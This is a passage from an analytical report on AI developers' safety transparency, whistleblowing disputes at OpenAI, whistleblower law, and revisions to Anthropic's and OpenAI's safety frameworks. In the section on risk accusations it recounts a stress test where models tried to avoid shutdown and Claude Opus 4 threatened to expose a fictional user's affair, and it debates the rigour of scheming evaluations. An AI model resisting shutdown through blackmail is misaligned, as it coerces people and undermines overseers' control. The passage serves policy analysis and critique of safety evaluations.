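Other researchers grade the companies instead of the models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each covering something a company could disclose, such as the computing power used in training. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the team gathered the information on the other six. The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each got 14.

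The fall in transparency scores since 2024 overstates how much less companies disclose. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) added new indicators, made several others harder to satisfy, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time. Among companies scored in both years, which all faced the same change in criteria, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6 points, OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The harder criteria alone are unlikely to explain Meta's and Mistral's large losses. Mistral may have lost points because it didn't submit a report in 2025, but Anthropic didn't submit one either.

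Wan and colleagues' most useful finding for judging danger is that companies published many evaluation results but often too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. That explanation would fit a market where customers can't easily judge safety, but five similar scores are weak evidence of a motive.

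One of the index's lead authors, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team states that it had finalised the scores by then, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. The review is a more useful safeguard than the timing, because a researcher who is looking for work at a company has an interest in its score before the job begins. The index rewards disclosure regardless of content, so a company gets credit for describing its risk tests even if the results are terrible.

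The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also tries to grade companies' conduct. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 2026 from public documents and a questionnaire, which five of the companies answered. Seven reviewers then graded each company in six areas, weighting the 37 indicators as they chose, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ in existential safety, which includes companies' plans for controlling highly advanced AI.

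These grades depend partly on the institute's politics. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, a public call to prohibit the development of AI far more capable than people until it can be made safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire. A developer that sincerely believes such a ban would be harmful can lose marks for disagreeing, even if it tests its models carefully. The reviewers include respected academics and the head of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the campaigners graded more harshly than the academics.

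Both indexes place Mistral and xAI near the bottom and rate Anthropic as more open than OpenAI. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the graders relied heavily on the same company documents, and a company that writes well about its safety work can do well in both.

### Accusations of playing risk down and up

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute accused companies of playing down risk. They concluded that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of the most advanced AI. Companies have an obvious motive to reassure the public, since fear may put off customers and lead legislators to regulate. But their leaders may also believe what they say, and the institute has its own reasons to find them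 complacent.

Developers can reply that they sometimes publish alarming results about their own models, but critics treat some of those publications as evidence of a bias toward overstating risk. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave several companies' models access to a fictional user's emails. The emails revealed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. All the models tried to avoid the shutdown, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had set out to produce this behaviour and had closed off the harmless alternatives one by one. The study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, said he wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risk.

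David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, objected that models are easy to steer towards results that grab headlines. In July 2025 researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that many studies of scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own aims, relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and drew exaggerated conclusions. Sacks claimed this showed that the method was "effectively designed to grab headlines". Séb Krier of Google DeepMind accused most of the papers of skipping basic rigour and interpreting cherry-picked results.

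Those who make this accusation cite attention, grants and favourable rules as motives. Harry Mayne, an Oxford researcher who studies evaluations, told Transformer that people in AI safety often talk about showing policymakers frightening demonstrations to get more funding. He considered this a valid tactic if kept separate from scientific measurement. Safety charities and their donors can also have a financial interest. A charity that holds Anthropic shares, or expects to receive some that employees have pledged, would gain from rules that Anthropic can meet more easily than smaller rivals. Yet those rules would cost Anthropic money too, and a donor who cared mainly about profit would have little reason to give the shares away.

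Lynch replied that the model could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, said the team had stated prominently that this was a stress test and not normal use, and that researchers weren't necessarily to blame for misleading headlines. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to his study being grouped with weaker work, since the institute had credited it with a strong control condition. The institute wrote that its criticisms didn't apply to every paper, and that it wanted better methods because the risks deserved to be taken seriously.

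The accusers also have interests. Sacks served an administration that had just revoked its predecessor's order on AI, and Krier works for one of Anthropic's competitors. The institute's criticism is more persuasive because a government body that tests for danger has little to gain from making the evidence of danger look weak.

Bad methods in safety research don't prove that the researchers want to frighten people. Mayne and colleagues reviewed 445 AI evaluations of many kinds and found that papers frequently claimed more than their evidence supported. If tests of ordinary abilities have the same faults as tests of scheming, the likelier causes are haste, poor training in experimental design and the usual rewards for a striking result. A review that scored safety papers and other papers separately would test the accusation better, and would support it if the safety papers overclaimed far more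 often.

The same company could both exaggerate and play down risks. It might publicise a dramatic danger that makes its technology look powerful, and say little about a dull one that would delay its next product. Outsiders could check for this by comparing what a developer tells customers, legislators and investors about the same model, and by tracking which of its planned tests go unpublished. Researchers can also write down their hypotheses before testing, as those at the AI Security Institute have begun to do. If alarming results mostly disappeared in such tests with proper controls, critics who accuse developers of exaggeration would have a strong case. The accusation that developers play down risks would be better supported if independent testers kept finding more danger than developers reported.

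Surveys of risk estimates could help, but comparing answers by employer isn't enough to show whether money influenced them. Suppose developers' staff put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent on average, and staff at safety charities put it at 20 percent. Salaries may have lowered the first figure, and donors may have raised the second. The gap may also exist because worried people chose to work at charities, much as some psychologists in Neal's survey chose clients who suited their views.

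A better survey would ask the same people before and after they changed jobs. If the risk estimates of those who joined a developer fell from 15 to 8 percent within a year, while those of people who had turned down similar offers stayed at 15, the new employer would be a likely cause. Even then, the new employees might have seen reassuring evidence that outsiders couldn't see. To distinguish knowledge from bias, the survey would also have to ask for forecasts that can be checked within a year, such as how many AI break-ins a government will confirm. Better-informed insiders should be more accurate on those questions, while biased ones should guess too low.

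## What employees have said and what it cost them

Employees of AI developers see test results and internal arguments that outsiders don't, and some have described them in public. But these employees chose to speak, many after resigning or losing their jobs, and money affects who speaks. Their accounts therefore can't show what a typical employee believes.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. The Information later reported that those who refused could lose vested shares, which were pay they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether former staff rarely criticised OpenAI because they were content or because they had signed.

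Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign an exit agreement that included a promise not to criticize the company, even though refusing meant he could lose his vested shares. He said the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and the New York Times valued them at about $1.7 million. After Vox published the terms in May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision on vested shares, and that the company had never taken back anyone's. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents containing the provision. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel vested shares, and it released them from the promise unless the promise was mutual.

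Even if Altman was right that OpenAI never took anyone's vested shares, the agreements could still have kept people quiet. If 50 people leave and 49 sign, the company has only one person whose shares it could take, and the public hears from only one critic.

Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he was sincere, because few people would risk most of their savings for the right to make a criticism they didn't believe. It is much weaker evidence that he was right about the danger. He also gained an audience and went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI.

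In July 2024, other OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. They alleged that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). Five senators also questioned the company about employee agreements. In Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, they noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers and asked whether it did so itself.

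### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI staff and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or withhold vested benefits because of such criticism;
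2. to give current and former staff an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
3. to let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept, since the employee would decide when the other channels had failed.

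According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members. Altman sat on that committee at the time, so a complaint about him could have gone to a group he belonged to.

Platformer criticized the signers for giving few details when they called the company reckless. Their confidentiality agreements may explain the lack of detail, but it left readers unable to judge how serious the risks were. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests that they expected signing to harm them.

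### When almost everyone signed

Seven months earlier, a far larger share of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter supporting the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed the letter, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

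At the time, OpenAI employees were waiting to sell shares to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the company's value earlier that year. The sale would probably have collapsed if Altman had not returned, so an employee with $1 million of shares to sell had a strong reason to want him back.

Employees also had other reasons to sign. The board had explained very little, colleagues were pressing each other to sign, and many staff trusted Altman. The Decoder noted that a law firm's investigation later cleared him. Comparing how often staff with many shares to sell and staff with none signed would help show whether money mattered, but no such comparison is public. The board also never said that it had dismissed Altman over safety. Still, a board that halts a product for safety reasons could face the same threat, because employees would lose money from that decision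 too.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had been campaigning inside the company to preserve a method of checking AI models. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read that text for signs of misbehaviour. Newer designs could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning.

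Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, describes what happened before the dismissals. By August, Balesni and others had written a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive and, with OpenAI's authorisation, shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with that inquiry, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's system and on the messaging app Signal.

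On 1 September, a news site published design details of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to delete automatically. The company dismissed all three about a week later. The researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking anything.

| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer |
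|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and left it in place after she asked to lose it; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

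Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express (2026). On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models, protect open discussion with outside researchers, and set clear rules on how staff may work with them. They wrote that their dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak".

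OpenAI answered the next day that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported that OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals and that OpenAI did not object to Wang's email access itself. The company has not said publicly what information anyone mishandled.

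Neither account is proven. OpenAI may have legal and privacy reasons to withhold its evidence, as even the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of the company, accepts. It also had reason to worry about protecting its secrets. In October, US prosecutors charged one of its engineers with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. All three researchers had expressed alarm publicly while OpenAI still employed them, and Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

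The researchers' account is plausible too. OpenAI dismissed three people on the same day, reportedly without written reasons, and all three had worked closely with outsiders on safety. The dispute is harder to settle because disappearing messages may have erased evidence for or against the researchers.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can enforce a real rule against its critics while ignoring other people who break it. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated employees who used Signal in the same way but had no dispute with management. Twenty House Democrats asked for similar information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their letter of 29 October asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. The letter requested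 answers by 13 November.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they could silence other employees. Staff who don't know which act got their colleagues fired may avoid anything like it, including ordinary conversations with an evaluator. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) had already warned that employees might withhold information from outside reviewers because they share in the rewards of a release or fear breaching a confidentiality agreement. Its suggested remedies include private interviews and a clear explanation of what staff may tell reviewers, much like what the three researchers requested.

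The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to break with METR, but it has not. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. But Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the access falls short of what Altman had promised.

### Earlier warnings and what came of them

In a similar dispute in April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he had received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak protection against espionage. He said the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Unlike Korbak,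 he says the company told him exactly which act it fired him for.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people familiar with the matter who said that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some of those employees concluded that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security. One of the article's sources said that in August 2026 a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, which suggests that the complaints had some basis.

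The House Democrats, citing the New York Times, said that two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, staff had identified a risk and executives put the release schedule first.

Cases where an employee warned of an accident beforehand may make employees look better at prediction than they are. Journalists search for earlier warnings after an accident, but they rarely write about an employee who predicted a disaster that never came. If a company kept dated records of every internal warning, an outsider could count how many proved right.

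### Coxon's resignation and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026 and warned that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, about two months before Anthropic's stock-market listing. Like Kokotajlo's refusal, his departure is evidence of sincerity, but his warning also drew lawmakers' attention, which someone who wants influence may value more than shares.

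Many others have called for caution and kept their jobs, which is the best evidence against the idea that AI companies silence their staff. In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Wang later put the number of signers at 1,386 and guessed they were 8 to 10 percent of all employees at these companies. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing.

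If Wang's guess is right, these companies employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people, and more than nine in ten did not sign. Some will have disagreed, and others may have feared the consequences or never read the letter. Signing may also have been fairly safe, because the signers wanted governments to slow every developer. An employee who asks to delay a particular model threatens the company's own revenue and gives rivals an advantage. The letter shows that staff can express general alarm, but it is weaker evidence of whether they can stop a release.

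### Reporting a concern inside the company

An employee who doesn't want to resign or go to the press can use the company's internal reporting channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin, has surveyed insiders about these channels, using questions it developed with Coventry University. It says it uses the answers for internal strategy and industry research, not to compare companies.

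AIWI's interviews give some idea of what employees fear. In *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, part of its 2025 campaign, one insider said they knew little about their company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using the official channel and thought dismissal less likely. These are individual accounts from people willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity, so they don't show how common such fears are. To show that, a survey would need to report how many employees it invited at each company, how many answered, and whether those who didn't answer differed in job or seniority from those who did.

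At the time of the campaign, five of the six companies AIWI had approached did not publish their whistleblowing policies. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a legal demand to stop.

OpenAI has published its whistleblowing policy, but Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found that it offers few specific guarantees. Complaints go through the legal team, which would also defend the company against them. Most staff can be fired without notice and lose future payouts. Some developers offer other channels, including board members, ethics officers and outside bodies, according to the companies' own answers collected in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). An employee who suspects executives of suppressing a test result would most need a channel that bypasses them.

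### Who remains to assess the risk

When worried employees leave, the remaining staff can be less worried on average without anyone having changed their mind. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that resignations had cut the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI from about 30 to 16.

Suppose that half of the original 30 put the chance of a catastrophe at 20 percent and the other half put it at 4 percent, for an average of 12 percent. If 11 of the worried staff and 3 of the others leave, the remaining 16 average 8 percent and the 14 who left average nearly 17 percent. A journalist who interviews only former employees would overstate how worried the original team was, and an executive who asks only the current team would understate it.

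We don't know how large the employees who left really thought the risk was, and people also resign for better pay or a new project. Some move to another developer. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly advanced AI, joined Anthropic in 2024. A company can also hire worried people. Balesni joined OpenAI after helping to lead a paper on monitoring models, and he publicly put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10 percent. OpenAI later dismissed him, which left it with one fewer worried person assessing risk, whatever the reason for the dismissal.

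Departures can weaken the safety team even when they put pressure on the company. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that developers respond to staff objections because they fear losing people they need. If so, threatening to resign may be more useful than resigning, since an employee who has left can no longer run a test or object to a release.

### What the law protects

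| | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, and colleagues with power to investigate |
| The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security flaws that could allow theft of the technology, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, Congress and superiors |
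| EU whistleblower rules, which cover the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company and public authorities; the public in limited cases |

SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reporting, but the dispute at OpenAI shows how narrow the law is. Korbak and Balesni probably count as people who assess risk, but SB 53 does not protect disclosures to METR or Redwood. It protects a complaint to a superior only if the employee reasonably believes that the complaint reveals a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger, so a general worry that future models will be harder to monitor might not qualify. The act also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which excludes many lesser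 harms.

SB 53 doesn't cover contractors either, although they do some of the testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, noted that wider coverage could improve accountability but would cost developers more because they would need extra reporting channels.

A law that protects only reports of lawbreaking would not cover much of what safety staff worry about, since few laws specify how thoroughly a developer must test a model. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on a draft of the California report, recommended protecting reports of serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. SB 53 and the federal bill both do this to some extent. But until Congress passes the federal bill, AI employees in states without a law like California's have to rely on older protections, which are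 generally weaker in private companies than in government.

Wiblin reports that a draft federal bill promoted by Anthropic would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Even if the bill left SB 53's whistleblower section unchanged, developers would have fewer legal duties for employees to cite when they report a breach.

The European rules protect more kinds of people, and they allow someone to go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But they apply to breaches of the AI Act. An engineer who thinks a lawful test was too short to find a danger would have to show reasonable grounds to believe the developer had broken a specific duty.

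## How written safety commitments changed under competition

An employee can report that a developer broke its own rules only if those rules are specific and still in force. Developers set their rules on testing and pausing in safety frameworks, which they write and can change themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added provisions to theirs on what they may do if a rival is less careful.

### Anthropic's first promise to pause

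In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to stop making its models more capable, or to delay releasing them, whenever it couldn't follow the safety procedures their abilities required. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on those used for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself without human help.

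Anthropic's staff had to test for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The tests were meant to give an early warning, with a sixfold margin before the real danger. If a model triggered one and the required security wasn't ready, training had to stop until the security was in place or staff had shown that the test was too cautious and replaced it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

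In a footnote to this version, Anthropic stated that dangerous models from other companies didn't make a dangerous model of its own acceptable. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic might then loosen its rules after consulting governments. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said it hoped other developers would adopt similar rules and start a "race to the top".

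Anthropic loosened several rules over the next two years for reasons unrelated to rivals. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold margin and the tests fixed in advance, and doubled the interval between tests to six months. It said that the shorter interval had led teams to favor frequent tests over good ones, and that nobody could yet measure such a margin reliably. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques out of others. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below, because it now considered the promise needlessly complex.

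The policy had also gained a footnote about rivals, probably in the October 2024 rewrite, since it isn't in Anthropic's lists of changes for 2025. Under the footnote in version 2.2 (May 2025), Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did lower the safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

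| Version | When Anthropic must pause or delay | How rivals affect the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | When the safety procedures for a model's level aren't ready | They don't, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2, May 2025 | When neither the required safeguards nor equivalent interim ones are ready | Anthropic may lower the safeguards if a rival passes a threshold unprotected |
| 3.0, February 2026 | When a highly capable model isn't shown to be safe enough, and Anthropic is clearly ahead or all relevant rivals are careful | They determine whether the duty to delay applies at all |

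### The conditions in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It commits the company to delay development and release in two situations:

1. Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and delay until it does. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
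2. There is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could adopt it at similar cost, but it does not necessarily promise a delay.

Under version 3.0, neither duty to delay applies if Anthropic is level with a careless rival, or if it can't tell how far along or how careful its rivals are. According to the policy, the company will often lack enough information to tell. Uncertainty had the opposite effect under version 2.2, which required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if staff couldn't show that it was safely below.

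In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. Nobody could show that the company had broken this statement of intent.

Both duties also depend on the definition of "highly capable". Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, a model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. If computing scale and efficiency together grow 9-fold in a normal year, they would grow about 81-fold at double the pace. The July revision specifies that the second test isn't met if AI speeds up research dramatically but other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic reasons that progress would then probably continue at its old pace. This forecast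 is sensible, but the exclusion makes the duty to delay less likely to apply.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total risk depends on all developers. If one stopped while others continued, Anthropic argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but gave up its unconditional promise because it expected the promise to become harmful.

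GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

Anthropic made a judgement of this kind on 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, when it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The company published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so it doesn't seem to have used the finding to avoid scrutiny. But the episode makes the concern about incentives more credible.

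Anthropic may report more honestly that a model has crossed a safety threshold if doing so triggers less burdensome requirements, but the report may then no longer stop anything. An outside body with the power to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold could report honestly even if the requirements stayed strict, because it would not have to pay for the safeguards.

Version 3.0 also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months and say when it considers a model seriously risky, even if rivals' models are just as risky. Under the July version, if Anthropic cites rivals as part of its case for going ahead, it must also explain what it knows about them, how that affected its judgement, and what it did to encourage regulation, all of which readers could later check.

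*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints about Anthropic from autumn 2026 by Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation. The list includes the loss of the company's unilateral commitments and a remark Calvin attributes to the company that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filtering of biology questions, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. thezvi accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced the decision in several cases.

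Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes sacrifice revenue, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the policy. A company can be careful in some cases and still have withdrawn a promise that bound it in others. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned about rivals in the later footnote. But Anthropic had rejected that excuse in the first version, so people who relied on that version in 2023 had good reason to think the promise didn't depend on what rivals did.

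### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI first published its safety framework in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out on 15 April 2025. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions. It would first:

1. confirm rigorously that the risks had actually changed;
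2. acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
3. judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. Its conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's footnote. The footnote allowed Anthropic to act when a rival was merely about to cross a threshold, and it set no minimum for the safeguards that would remain.

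The third condition is weaker than it looks because, once a rival has released a dangerous model, almost any single addition to the total risk can seem small. If the fourth condition means that OpenAI's safeguards must be more protective than the rival's, then the rival's safeguards set the minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts at misuse and the rival's stop 60 percent. OpenAI could lower its own to 70 percent and still be more protective than the rival, although 30 times as many attempts would succeed. A third developer with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's weaker safeguards to justify lowering its own.

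OpenAI has since added to the Preparedness Framework and promised to rewrite it. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Calvin's list includes the accusation that Anthropic started this practice with a weaker document that contains nothing binding on models used inside the company.

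In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said that models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, and that the incident wasn't the only reason for the rewrite. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* lists some of the new measures, including a monitoring system designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour.

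OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November 2026, describes further changes that make the company's practices stricter. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to customers. The company also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. If the clause on rivals remains after the rewrite, it could still undo some of these changes.

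### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

| Framework | Who decides | Who else must approve | Must an outside assessor agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody, though the board and the trust hear of the decision before the company goes ahead | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The same two | The board and the trust, if a comparison with rivals plays a major role | No |
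| OpenAI, 2025 version | Management, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | Nobody routinely, though a board committee oversees | No |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Requiring approval from the board and the trust makes it harder to use rivals as an excuse, because the trustees have no financial interest in the company. But the officer also decides how to interpret the policy, which could include judging whether a comparison with rivals played a "major" role.

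Outside reviewers have less power. Anthropic must have them review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or if the trust asks. They may publish their disagreement, but they can't block a release. Before July, the full report went to all staff with ordinary clearance. Now the company only has to show it to at least 200 employees. Anthropic attributes this change to the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth.

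The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations to management, which makes the decisions. According to the November post, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with that group, so it is unclear whether the group sees all of them.

At both companies, then, the executives responsible for revenue also decide whether a costly rule applies. Under the clauses about rivals, they also have to judge companies whose internal tests they can't see.

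### When it makes sense to keep going

The argument against a careful developer stopping alone is sound only if its rival is less careful and would carry on regardless. Staying in the race must also let the careful developer reduce the danger by more than its own models add to it.

Suppose a careless rival's model has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful developer's model would add an independent 2 percent chance. If the careful developer stops, the total risk is 10 percent. If it continues, and its research and example cut the rival's risk to 7 percent, the total is 1 − 0.93 × 0.98, or about 8.9 percent, so continuing is safer. If they cut the rival's risk only to 9 percent, the total is about 10.8 percent and stopping is safer. The rival's risk would also be 9 percent if the research removed three points but the added competition made the rival hurry, adding two back.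 Race models predict this reaction, but it is usually missing from the argument for continuing.

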